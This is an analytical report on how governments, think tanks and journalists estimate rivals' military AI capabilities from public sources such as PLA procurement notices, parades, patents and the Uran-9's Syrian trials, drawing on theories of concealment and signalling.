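# How states misjudge rivals' military AI from open sources

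## Military AI, open sources and the people who assess them

Governments want to know what a rival's armed forces can do with artificial intelligence (AI), but the rival rarely tells them. Much of the evidence they use instead is public, including purchasing notices, journal articles, patents, speeches and parades. Think tanks and journalists use the same material. It may be incomplete or out of date, and analysts can misread it, so their estimates can be much too high or too low.

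One Chinese notice illustrates how hard it is to draw conclusions from open sources. In 2023 or 2024, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publicly invited bids for a system that would control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the request, which was among more than 9,000 AI-related notices from those two years.

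Somebody in the PLA with money to spend wanted such a system and thought a company might supply it. The analyst may also suspect that the PLA had no satisfactory system at the time, but that inference is weaker because armies also seek second suppliers or better versions of what they already own. The notice is not evidence that any company bid, that the winner's software worked or that any unit received it. The word "control" is also vague. It could mean assigning routes to 80 drones that otherwise fly themselves, or directing all of them against a ship whose crew is jamming the radio link. Probasco and colleagues caution that nobody can tell from the requests whether they led to workable systems.

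### The PLA and its AI programme

The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, whose leader, Xi Jinping, has made AI a military priority. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), describes the three steps of PLA modernisation in Chinese official language. Mechanization gives the force modern weapons in quantity. Informatization connects those weapons through information technology, so that they produce and share data. Intelligentization builds AI into weapons, command and operations to manage that data and speed up decisions. Xi wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. In July 2026 he told a meeting of party leaders that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system", according to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026).

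China's state arms manufacturers have struggled with AI, and the PLA has turned to the commercial sector under military-civil fusion, China's policy of drawing civilian technology into defence. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) treats the policy as a way to mobilise civilian AI for strategic advantage. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and found that most suppliers were already private technology companies founded after 2010. Military-civil fusion is probably also why the PLA advertises such sensitive needs, since it hopes to reach companies that have never sold to it.

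### What military AI covers

In target recognition, software finds and identifies objects such as ships or vehicles in images, sonar recordings and other sensor data. The US military divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and when to use it, engaging the target, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues read concerned the first three steps.

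Decision-support systems combine reports from many sources into one picture for a commander, and some propose courses of action. The American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta are two examples. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in 2025 that their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and estimated that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify the claim, according to its report in the Taipei Times (2025).

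AI drone control ranges from a single aircraft that recognises and follows a target to a swarm whose members divide the work among themselves. In cyber operations, AI can help defenders spot intruders and trace them to their origin, and help attackers find a way in. Logistics applications include stock control, transport and maintenance. Much military AI also handles office work or routine seamanship. For example, the PLA has asked for software to translate Ukrainian documents and to predict tides and fog.

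Military AI has so many uses that a single ranking of two countries means little. A force may be good at using AI to manage spare parts but poor at using it to recognise submarines.

### From idea to competent use

Military AI capability means what a force can reliably do in operations with AI. Plans, purchases and demonstrations come earlier, and an application usually passes through several stages before it becomes a capability.

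| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Idea | Officers or scholars have described a use for AI |
| Research | A laboratory has made a method work on test data or in simulation |
| Purchase | A military buyer has signed a contract |
| Prototype | Developers have built a working example and tried it out |
| Fielding | The force has issued a working system to units that are trained to use it |
| Competent use | Those units get the result they want in operations, against an opponent who is trying to stop them |

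The order can vary. A company may build a prototype at its own expense before anyone buys it, and projects can stop at any point. The request for the 80-aircraft system falls between an idea and a purchase, because the PLA had asked for the system but the notice doesn't show that it bought one.

A military can be at different stages with different AI applications in the same year. Wang and colleagues examined PLA publications from January 2024 to July 2025 and found accounts of units in several regions of China using AI to manage logistics information. For collaboration among multiple machines, which swarms require, they found conceptual discussion but no concrete application. They add that academic journals may not represent what the PLA does in practice, so an application's absence from the journals is weak evidence that the PLA isn't using it.

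Later public claims involve larger swarms. In January 2026, Chinese state television broadcast a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology in which, it said, one soldier could control more than 200 drones (Rediff, *One operator, 200 drones*, 2026). *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that the state-owned electronics group CETC has claimed that one person can control a swarm of 96. These figures and the earlier request for 80 don't establish a trend, because nothing public connects the request to either system, and the PLA's university and CETC may not mean the same thing by "control". If the television account is accurate, it is good evidence of a prototype, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary unit could repeat the performance.

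CETC's own Intelligent Technology Research Institute made a similar point in September 2026, writing that hundreds of drones in flight easily impress people, but that "looking impressive is not the same as being combat-effective". *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarised the institute's article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The institute considered coordinating large fixed-wing swarms a solved problem. It had not yet seen a solution for keeping mixed swarms of land, sea and air machines working when an enemy disrupts them, and it wanted better detection of small targets against a cluttered background. Because CETC develops swarms, there is reason to treat its claims of success with more caution than its admissions, though an institute that wants research money also has some reason to advertise unsolved problems.

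The last stage depends on people and organisation as much as on software. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) argue in *Peace Disease* that equipment and technology do not directly translate into military effectiveness. They drew partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt with the PLA directly. They think the PLA's pairing of military commanders with political commissars could slow its reactions in combat, and that it could have serious trouble with unplanned targets. They also list falsified training certifications among the ways corruption might weaken the force. A unit with a false training record may have a good swarm controller but be unable to use it well.

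Analysts of military AI have often paid too much attention to states' plans. CSET observed in 2021 that most analyses focused more on what states hoped to do in future than on what they could do at the time.

### Who makes the assessments

In this field, open source means any publicly or commercially available material used for intelligence. The term is unrelated to open-source software, which is code that anyone may inspect and reuse. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines open-source intelligence (OSINT) in *The IC OSINT Strategy 2024-2026* as intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available material.

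Secret collection uses other sources, such as human agents and intercepted signals. China's defence industry uses much the same categories. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, found a Chinese patent application from December 2024 in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on a combination of open-source, human, signals, geospatial and technical intelligence. In practice, open and secret evidence differ in who selects them. A government or company decides what to publish, whereas an intercept may catch something its owner meant to keep secret. Outsiders can often check open material, and analysts can discuss it without exposing an agent. The boundary is not always clear, since commercial firms now sell satellite images of a kind that only governments once had.

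Intelligence agencies have done open-source work since at least 1941, when the United States set up the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which the agencies used largely for translations of the foreign press. Its modern counterpart, the Open Source Enterprise, does the bulk of American open-source work, according to CSIS's *The IC's New OSINT Strategy Gets the Basics Right*. The current strategy, quoted in CIA's *A Roundtable Debate About OSINT*, calls open-source intelligence (OSINT) "the INT of first resort", where "INT" is shorthand for a type of intelligence. Defence ministries also publish assessments. The Pentagon issues an annual public report on the PLA, and the 2025 edition described China's build-up as "historic", according to Noury (2025), *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*. Such reports may draw on secret information. Legislative committees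 hold hearings and publish their own investigations.

Think tanks and journalists have no intercepted communications to check public notices against, so they rely on patiently reading many documents. For its 2025 report, Reuters went through hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters later reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and concluded that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems, as Baptista (2026) describes in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*.

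Foreign militaries also assess their rivals from open sources. China is trying to learn from the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026), but a country can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting. The PLA's years of investment in swarms are probably also skewing the lessons it draws from Ukraine and the Middle East, according to *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The PLA has also asked for AI tools to collect foreign laboratory research and think-tank reports, so an American study of Chinese procurement may itself become raw material for a Chinese assessment of the United States.

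The main kinds of public material are these:

- In a request for proposal (RFP), a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids.
- Contract awards record who won the work and sometimes the price.
- Journal articles by officers and military academics present concepts, experiments and criticism of their own side.
- Patent applications describe inventions that a university, company or military institute wants to protect.
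- Speeches and official newspapers carry the leadership's priorities to the force and the public.
- Parades, exhibitions and televised tests put equipment on view under conditions that the organisers choose.
- Companies' product pages and brochures list what they offer for sale, such as the drone data link with a range of 100 kilometres that Hosford thought unusual for a civilian market.
- Commercial satellite images and amateur footage show equipment and activity that a government may not have chosen to display.

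### Four sources of confusion

People who discuss rivals' military AI often run together four different things: uncertainty, information asymmetry, misperception and deception.

Uncertainty is a gap in knowledge. Experts told Euronews in June 2026 that the true extent of China's military AI remained unclear despite its public displays (*'AI is the key to global power status'*, 2026). Both sides can share an uncertainty. For example, nobody in Beijing or Washington can be sure how a mixed swarm would cope with heavy jamming in a war that has not happened.

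Information asymmetry exists when one side knows something relevant that the other does not. In November 2024, for example, the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled the order, but the PLA presumably knows.

A misperception is a false belief about a rival. For example, an American planner would have a misperception if they were certain that the 80-aircraft system was in service when no prototype had ever worked.

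Deception is a deliberate attempt to produce a false belief. For example, an army might televise a drone swarm that it says one operator controls, while a dozen other pilots help fly it off camera.

An analyst who writes "we do not know whether the PLA bought the robot dogs" has made no mistake, but lacks information that the PLA has. This asymmetry shrinks only when the better-informed side discloses something or the other side finds it out, whereas further testing may reduce an uncertainty that both sides share. Misperception can occur without deception, because people can misread an honest document, and deception fails if nobody believes it. A misperception may survive any amount of new material if the analyst keeps reading it in the same way. States have motives both to hide and to exaggerate what they own, but a surprising gap in the public record is not by itself a sign of either.

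Capability also differs from intention. The PLA's ability to direct 80 aircraft against a fleet depends on software, radio links and training, while a decision by China's leaders to order such an attack would depend on their aims and on what they expect to happen next. The PLA's notice is decent evidence that it intends to acquire something, but not that it intends to attack. The subject here is capability, and intentions matter only where an analyst has used them to fill a gap in the evidence about what a force can do.

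## What a state knows about its own AI and a rival cannot see

An information asymmetry always concerns a particular question, such as how often a Chinese ship-recognition model mistakes a fishing boat for a frigate in fog. If the PLA has tested for this and the United States has not seen the results, the PLA has private information, meaning knowledge of its own capability or resolve that its rival cannot observe. If nobody has run the test, neither side knows the answer and there is no asymmetry.

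A rival can know more about a system than its owner does. American engineers might discover that a certain paint pattern makes the PLA's model miss a ship, and the PLA might have no idea. Something like this has happened with older weapons. Green and Long (2017) write in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s and kept this secret so that the Soviets would not make the boats quieter. Until a spy ring told Moscow, the Americans knew better than the Soviets how easy the submarines were to find.

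### A silo and a targeting model

Digging a missile silo takes months, and satellites can photograph the work. Analysts can count the silos, and their number limits how many missiles a country could launch from them. That limit can't change much in a week. Photographs don't show whether a silo holds a missile, or how accurate that missile is.

A targeting model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, so the number of copies means little. Its developers can replace it overnight, after which the same drone may recognise twice as many types of vehicle, or fewer if the update went wrong. A small model can run on ordinary hardware, including a chip inside the drone. Two drones that look identical in a photograph may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A commander wants to know how often the model is right and under what conditions, but only tests show that, and armies rarely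 let outsiders see them.

Some of the infrastructure behind a model is easier for a rival to observe. Large data centres need buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and chips leave traces in trade records and company accounts. The supply of data centres and chips limits how much training a country can do and how many large models it can run at once, but it is much weaker evidence about a targeting model small enough to fit on a drone.

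Foreign militaries can watch exercises from distant ships and aircraft, count the drones and record their radio signals, but they may not learn how hard the organisers made the exercise. Combat is better evidence, because the other side sees which weapons hit it and can collect the wreckage, but China has not fought a major war since 1979. Civilian industry is another source of evidence, and Hosford calls data from China's civilian drone makers and research institutes a "treasure trove" for anyone assessing the country's military technology.

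### Telling military use from civilian use

A state may see a rival's technology without knowing what it is for. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two properties of a technology explain much of why states have managed to limit some weapons by treaty and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

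They judge distinguishability by four things:

- the technology's physical form
- how far military and civilian versions share a path through development and production
- whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable pattern
- how fast an owner could convert civilian equipment to military use

For integration they ask how many different tasks the technology performs, and how cheaply another user can adopt it.

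Soviet rockets show that a state can see a rival's equipment without being able to tell whether it is military. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main launch sites of the Soviet space programme, but it could not easily separate space launchers from intercontinental missiles, because the Soviets used the same boosters and launch facilities for both. By the late 1960s the Soviets were putting missiles into hardened silos, while space rockets still flew from well-known sites above ground. In a 1971 estimate, American analysts could easily tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to changes in the rockets and bases, and little of it to better satellites.

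Anyone with satellite pictures can find a large computing cluster, but they can't tell from the pictures whether it is training a customer-service chatbot or a model that picks targets.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell military use from civilian use? | How widely is it in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos, since about 1970 | Yes, because space rockets use different sites | Narrowly, for strategic strike |
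| Biotechnology, since 1953 | No, because many of the same agents have peaceful and military uses | Very widely in civilian life, though only specialised military units handle biological weapons |
| Drones, since 2006 | Often not, because many military and civilian models look the same | Widely in both |
| Decision-support software | Mostly not, because a program that combines reports on a map could serve a fire brigade or an artillery staff | Widely in both |
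| Large computing clusters | The building is visible, but the work inside is not | Very widely in both |

The first three rows follow Vaynman and Volpe's ratings, with silos standing in for their category of long-range rockets. The last two apply their criteria to cases they did not rate. Their data set covers 24 technologies that are weapons or carry weapons, and leaves out support functions and means of production. They expected most of what they left out to be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which fits the last two rows. A cluster inside a military base would be easier to classify than one a cloud company rents to thousands of customers.

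Integrating AI into other military systems makes the transparency–security trade-off severe, because inspecting the AI can expose those systems too. States accepted inspections of nuclear plants partly because an inspector there learns little about the rest of the armed forces. An inspector with access to decision-support software might learn what a military's sensors can detect and how its staff plan.

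Vaynman and Volpe mention AI only in their conclusion, where they predict that military AI will be hard to tell from civilian AI, with any signs of its purpose buried in source code. An inspector would learn even less from source code than they suggest, because a modern model's behaviour depends on its trained parameters. Nobody can reliably predict from those parameters how the model will respond to a camouflaged tank, so an inspector would have to run it on test images.

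Their framework is also limited when applied to AI, because distinguishability concerns only what a technology is for. That is obvious for some military AI, such as the software in a homing torpedo. But outsiders don't know how well the software works, and with AI this is often the larger gap in their knowledge.

### What a military does not know about its own AI

Even the state that owns a military AI system may not know how well it works. A PLA laboratory can measure its model's accuracy on its own test images, but it can't fully reproduce how an enemy will hide, jam and deceive, or what tired crews will do with the model's advice.

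According to Liang, CETC has listed five qualities that make a drone swarm effective in battle, including survivability, situational awareness, and planning and decision-making. Engineers can measure planning speed in peacetime, but survivability depends on the enemy. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed what it called a full demonstration of Atlas, a swarm system made up of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. Outsiders don't know how many launches failed in rehearsal, though the developers presumably do. Neither side can be sure how many of the drones would get through American jamming, and American engineers may be better informed about this because they know their jammers.

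Secrecy can make this ignorance worse. The naval strategist James Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a weapon kept entirely secret is likely to underperform, because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Secrecy also keeps information from people within the government. According to Green and Long, even many participants in classified American war games lack clearance for the most secret programmes and have to trust that these will work. One war gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A state's knowledge of its own AI may be held by a few dozen engineers and officials, while the generals who would rely on the system have seen only a summary. If subordinates have falsified the training records, the generals may know less than a careful foreign analyst.

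### Why states do not simply tell the truth

Governments could avoid many mistakes about each other by sharing what they privately know, but they have incentives to hide or misrepresent it. The political scientist James Fearon described these incentives in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain how bargaining can fail and end in war. They also operate in peacetime. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions. It may instead hide its strength to keep a rival from preparing for it, or to preserve the chance of a successful first strike. It may also hide its willingness to fight, so as not to look like the aggressor.

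Rivals know about these incentives and discount what they hear. In Fearon's model, when an announcement has no downside, a weak state has every reason to make the same one as a strong state, so the listener learns nothing from it. An announcement becomes informative when it has a downside that a weaker state would want to avoid. Fearon's examples of these "costly signals" include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliance treaties.

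A display of military AI is evidence of a capability only to the extent that a state without that capability would be less likely to stage it. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's drone swarm works under jamming, and the rival then broadcasts a film of the swarm in flight. If the rival would have broadcast the same film whether or not the swarm worked under jamming, the analyst should still think 30%. Now suppose the rival invites foreign officers to bring their own jammers. The analyst believes that an army with a working swarm would do this 90% of the time, and an army with a faulty swarm 10% of the time. After the invitation, the analyst should put the chance that the swarm works at 0.3 × 0.9 divided by (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 79%.

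Armies don't invite rivals to inspect their drone swarms, because the visitors would learn how to jam them. Japan had a similar problem in 1904. Just before the Russo-Japanese War, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. He had better information than the Russians. Japan's intelligence service had given its army a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and Japanese leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own forces. Among Europeans, only Japan's British allies had a good idea of these improvements.

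Fearon argues that Japan could not have corrected the Russians' mistake by talking to them. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win. A navy that wanted to prove its AI could detect a rival's submarines would face the same problem. The rival could easily dismiss a bare claim, but might learn from a convincing proof which sounds to suppress.

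Exaggeration has its own well-known cases, such as Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles.

### When a state gains by showing a weapon

Fearon conceded that nobody had worked out the theory of concealment in detail. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long took up the part about long peacetime competition, focusing on clandestine capabilities, which may stop working altogether once a rival understands them. A new tank is still useful after the enemy has heard of it, but a cyber attack through a flaw in the enemy's software may not be, because the enemy can repair the flaw.

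They think the choice to reveal or hide a capability depends mainly on whether the state has other ways of doing the same job and how easily the rival could respond. A state can reveal a capability that it could replace and that the rival would struggle to counter, but it should hide one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. The other combinations are harder to decide.

American submarine tracking is a good example, as Austin Long explained in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), a podcast interview. In the 1960s, tracking Soviet submarines could warn the United States of a coming major war when hardly anything else could, and American officials believed that the Soviets could fix the weakness fairly easily. They kept the ability secret until the spy John Walker and his associates gave it away. The Soviets then built longer-range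 missiles and kept their submarines close to home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the Americans had regained some of the ability, and admirals now discussed it openly in testimony to Congress. The Americans had become confident that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quiet submarines, even if they knew about the tracking. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the "mountain" of American military industry was too high to climb.

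Green and Long also describe Canopy Wing, an American electronic warfare programme meant to interfere with Soviet command systems. The United States apparently kept it secret because the Soviets could have closed the gaps it exploited. The evidence comes from East German intelligence sources, so it is weaker than the evidence for the submarine case. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to expose Soviet lies about shooting down a Korean airliner. The administration had other ways to listen, and it probably expected the Soviet air defence forces to resist changing their procedures because doing so would be expensive.

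Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime. In a crisis, the rival can back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* gives three reasons a state might still reveal one during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of nerves, and to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

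A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth capability was real, and allegedly fed them false details about the technology. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Thomas Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal a weapon so that competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. Such a display may be truthful and still mislead foreign analysts.

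### Which AI capabilities to expect in public

If Green and Long are right, armies should hide methods of attacking a rival's AI more carefully than almost anything else. Suppose again that the US Navy has found a pattern that makes a PLA model overlook ships. PLA engineers who learned of it could collect examples and retrain the model, perhaps within weeks, whereas a Soviet shipyard needed years to build a quieter submarine. Cyber tools need similar secrecy because a software patch may be enough to defeat them. Armies should also hide the conditions under which their own recognition models fail, since an enemy could create those conditions.

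States are probably more willing to advertise numbers, range and speed, because a rival that learns of a truck-launched swarm of 96 drones still has to spend money and time finding a way to stop it. With many systems, armies will probably show what the system does but hide how it works. For example, an army might film a swarm taking off and forming up but not disclose its radio frequencies, its software or the number of failed attempts. They are also likely to say much more about how fast decision-support software produces plans than about how often those plans are bad.

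The public record of a rival's military AI should therefore include many systems but few error rates. Some of the advertised systems will be strong and hard to counter, so their owner loses little by showing them. Others will be weak, and their owner hopes to benefit from a reputation they don't deserve. Observers usually can't tell from the display which kind they are seeing.

### China's parade of uncrewed systems

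China's military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 is a useful test because, according to the defence publisher Janes, the State Council Information Office had said two weeks earlier that all the equipment on show would be "currently active main battle systems".

The parade gave uncrewed weapons as much prominence as missiles. Asia Society's *China's Victory Parade Flexes Military and Diplomatic Clout* lists two very large underwater vehicles, the HSU-100 and the mine-laying AJX-002, and trucks carrying large drones that resembled "loyal wingmen", which are meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The display is roughly what the conceal-or-reveal argument predicts, but it is weak evidence for the argument because a parade can show only physical objects. Observers could not see whether the drones had the software to follow a fighter through a battle.

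Outside experts had trouble saying what some of the vehicles were for. In The Standard's *Show of might as China displays weapons in military parade* (2025), the defence analyst Alex Luck called the HSU-100 "presumably a reconnaissance design" and found the AJX-002 more mysterious.

The claim about active service is hard to assess because the phrase is so loose. Luck made this point with the example of the GJ-11, an uncrewed combat aircraft, in Domino Theory's *China showcases its military might with new vehicles and drones on display*. China first showed the GJ-11 in 2019. Six years later, he said, the air force still did not have significant numbers in service, and the aircraft had been in continuous "operational evaluation". An official could call such an aircraft active without lying, but under the stages of capability described earlier, it would be a prototype or at the very start of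 fielding.

The evidence for some of the crewed aircraft was better. On 22 September the PLA released footage of several types from the parade, including the naval version of the J-35 fighter, taking off from the aircraft carrier Fujian. The footage came from the PLA itself and shows only take-offs, but it would have been much harder to produce without working aircraft than a parade display.

Many Western analysts estimated in 2024 that China would not deploy the FH-97, a stealthy wingman drone, at scale before 2029. After the parade, NIDS, the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, thought that if the equipment and the official explanations were what they seemed, one could presume that the PLA was rapidly getting such drones ready. It also thought it reasonable to suppose that China was moving faster than the United States, whose comparable YFQ-42 had first flown only a week before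 the parade. NIDS was right to state its condition, but nearly all of the conclusion depends on it, and the history of the GJ-11 is a reason not to assume it. The parade is good evidence that China has built the airframes and wants people to see them, but it should change an estimate of the fielding date only slightly.

Almost everything that matters about military AI is hidden from outside observers, and visible equipment has misled them before. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak observing that Cold War Soviet warships looked formidable because their designers put missiles, guns and antennas on the upper decks. American ships kept their missiles inside the hull and looked unimpressive, but Luttwak thought them far superior.

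### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is a rare case in which outsiders can compare an advertised system with detailed findings from the country's own defence ministry. It is an uncrewed ground vehicle the size of a small tank, armed with a 30-millimetre cannon and machine guns. A human operator controls it by radio, so it mainly tested robotics and radio links, though its makers were trying to give it more autonomy.

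Russia had promoted the Uran-9, an unmanned ground vehicle, for about two years when it revealed in May 2018 that it had tried it in Syria. A month earlier, Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at one of the Russian defence ministry's institutes, had described the results at a conference at a naval academy in St Petersburg. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Samuel Bendett, 2018) and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* both describe his talk.

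The Uran-9's designers intended it to operate up to three kilometres from its controller, but among low-rise buildings in Syria it worked at only 300 to 500 metres. Operators lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon fired late six times and failed completely once. The vehicle could shoot only when standing still, because its weapons and sights were not stabilised, and its suspension needed frequent repairs in the field. Anisimov concluded that Russian vehicles of this type could not yet do their job in conventional combat, and thought it would take another 10 to 15 years before they could.

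*This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria*, in The National Interest, reports that someone told Jane's the opposite, that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment". Anisimov is the better witness because he gave his name and exact figures, and he was criticising his own side's equipment in front of colleagues who could have contradicted him. But the two published accounts of his talk do not confirm each other, since both depend on what he said, and Bendett adds "if true".

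Some of the trouble was visible in advance. Bendett went back to a public video of the Uran-9 on a test range and noticed that the vehicle fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when stationary. The range was also mostly open ground, with few of the obstacles that block radio signals in a town. Many viewers probably still assumed that the vehicle would perform as advertised.

The case complicates Fearon's picture of a state as a single actor that decides what to reveal. Bendett thinks that Russian manufacturers, like American ones, sometimes promote products to create demand before anyone has shown that they work. Their audience is the defence ministry and perhaps foreign buyers, and any effect on rival governments may be incidental. The ministry's researchers wanted better vehicles and had reason to be frank. The ministry may have discovered some of the problems only in Syria.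 If so, Russia and its rivals had both been unaware of them, and the advertising was at least partly sincere. In January 2019 Task & Purpose, an American military news site, reported that the Russian army was adopting the Uran-9 despite its failures.

### Models that laboratories hold back

The parade and the Uran-9 could lead analysts to overestimate a rival's strength. Unreleased AI models can lead them to underestimate it, since a laboratory may hold back a model that is stronger than anything it sells, for instance because it is still testing the model or thinks it unsafe to release.

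A company that holds a model back for safety can mislead a foreign analyst much as deliberate concealment would, even though it doesn't intend to. An analyst in Beijing can buy access to the public models and test them thoroughly, but the results give only a minimum for what American laboratories can do. Because companies have commercial reasons to release their best models, the analyst may naturally assume that the best model on sale is close to the best in existence, and will be wrong whenever a laboratory is holding back something much stronger.

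A government can also lack information about AI built in its own country, because a company may know things about its models that the defence ministry doesn't. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons from 43 role-playing games about competition over advanced AI, warns that people with only public information are likely to have a limited or flawed picture. The games are not evidence about how real governments behave, but the warning would apply to any government whose laboratories keep their best models private.

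A powerful model in a laboratory also needs much more work before a military can use it. It isn't connected to a navy's sensors, no officer has trained with it, and its developers may have trouble controlling it. Beijing could therefore underestimate the best American model and still overestimate what American forces can do with AI.

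## What published documents prove about military AI

A claim about a military system is unverified if nobody outside the organisation that made the claim has established that it is true. The document containing the claim may still be authentic. For example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University did publish a claim about high-speed battle planning. Reuters could not verify it, but the software may well be as fast as the researchers said.

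Analysts can often authenticate a public document by checking where it appeared, whether the unit or company named in it exists, and whether similar documents have the same format. To find out whether the system in the document works, they need other evidence, such as test results, wreckage or a well-placed witness.

### How far each kind of document goes

A procurement notice is evidence that a buyer wants something, and any performance figures in it are requirements. In one notice, the PLA asked for cameras that could identify a person from a picture of the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy. A careless reader could easily report that PLA cameras are 97% accurate. The buyer publishes a contract award when it chooses a supplier, so the award is evidence of a purchase but can't show what the supplier later delivered.

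Journal articles range from speculation to laboratory results. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) collects what Chinese military researchers have written about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models anyone can download. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology wrote in one paper that DeepSeek's design used about 40% less energy in training than systems comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4, at equal accuracy. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training energy when it released the model, so the comparison must rest on an estimate. Experts at a PLA artillery academy reportedly preferred DeepSeek's V3 model to its R1 for small autonomous machines because V3 was more compact. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two are the same size, so either the experts or the summary of their work is wrong.

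The complaints in these journals are better evidence. Chinese defence institutes found that DeepSeek's response times fluctuated, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the test samples were too small for statistical confidence. Someone must have run tests to learn this, so the complaints are evidence that the work reached the research stage.

A patent application describes an invention in enough detail for a specialist to reproduce it, but the applicant doesn't have to show a working product. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* says the PLA's patent applications show that the PLA has "designed" methods and systems for using generative AI in intelligence work, and a patent application can prove little more than that.

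Official statements can support any stage in principle, because officials may have secret information, but the exact wording matters. DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the PLA, which called language models "useful for a range of military applications" and said that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to use private companies' advances. Both statements are about what the PLA could do. A US State Department spokesperson went further in 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. "Support" is vague, and although Washington may have good evidence for the claim, the public can't assess it.

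| Document | Furthest stage it can support by itself | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement notice | Between idea and purchase | Whether anyone supplied the system |
| Contract award | Purchase | Whether the supplier delivered it and it worked |
| Journal article | Research, if it reports tests | Whether the results hold outside the laboratory |
| Patent application | Research | Whether anyone built the invention |
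| Company announcement | Prototype | Whether it performs as advertised and any unit has it |
| Official statement | Any stage, depending on what the speaker knows | The evidence behind it |

### CSET's 9,000 requests

The study by Probasco and colleagues that found the request for a system to control 80 aircraft is probably the most detailed public account of what the PLA has asked for. They filtered PLA procurement documents published in 2023 and 2024 and identified more than 9,000 related to AI, using a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to check each document against a written definition. The researchers then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

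The definition is broad, covering anything that "may involve" developing or deploying AI, hardware that may enable it, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. The researchers also say where they included doubtful notices. Requests about maintaining networks seldom mentioned an AI technique, and some requests about tracking satellites were so short that "algorithm" might have meant ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers assumed that requests about the sea had a military or security purpose because the PLA had made them, although the same data can help fishing boats.

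The figure of 9,000 therefore counts public notices with a possible connection to AI. The number of projects may be smaller, because the collection mixes several kinds of notice, and one purchase could produce both a disclosure that the buyer intends to purchase something and an open invitation to bid.

Most of the requests had small budgets, many set deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying out many ideas and may have low expectations of each. That is plausible for most of the research requests, but short deadlines also suit a buyer who wants an existing product. One security system was to include more than 1,000 cameras, over 250 drones and over 130 pairs of translation glasses. A supplier could probably find most of these on the market, and a base might be using them within a year. A short contract for an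 algorithm that recognises submarines by their sound is more likely to produce a report and some test code.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether workable systems resulted and that they have no information on how well any system performed in testing or operations. They also say that measuring the PLA's adoption of AI is beyond the scope of their study.

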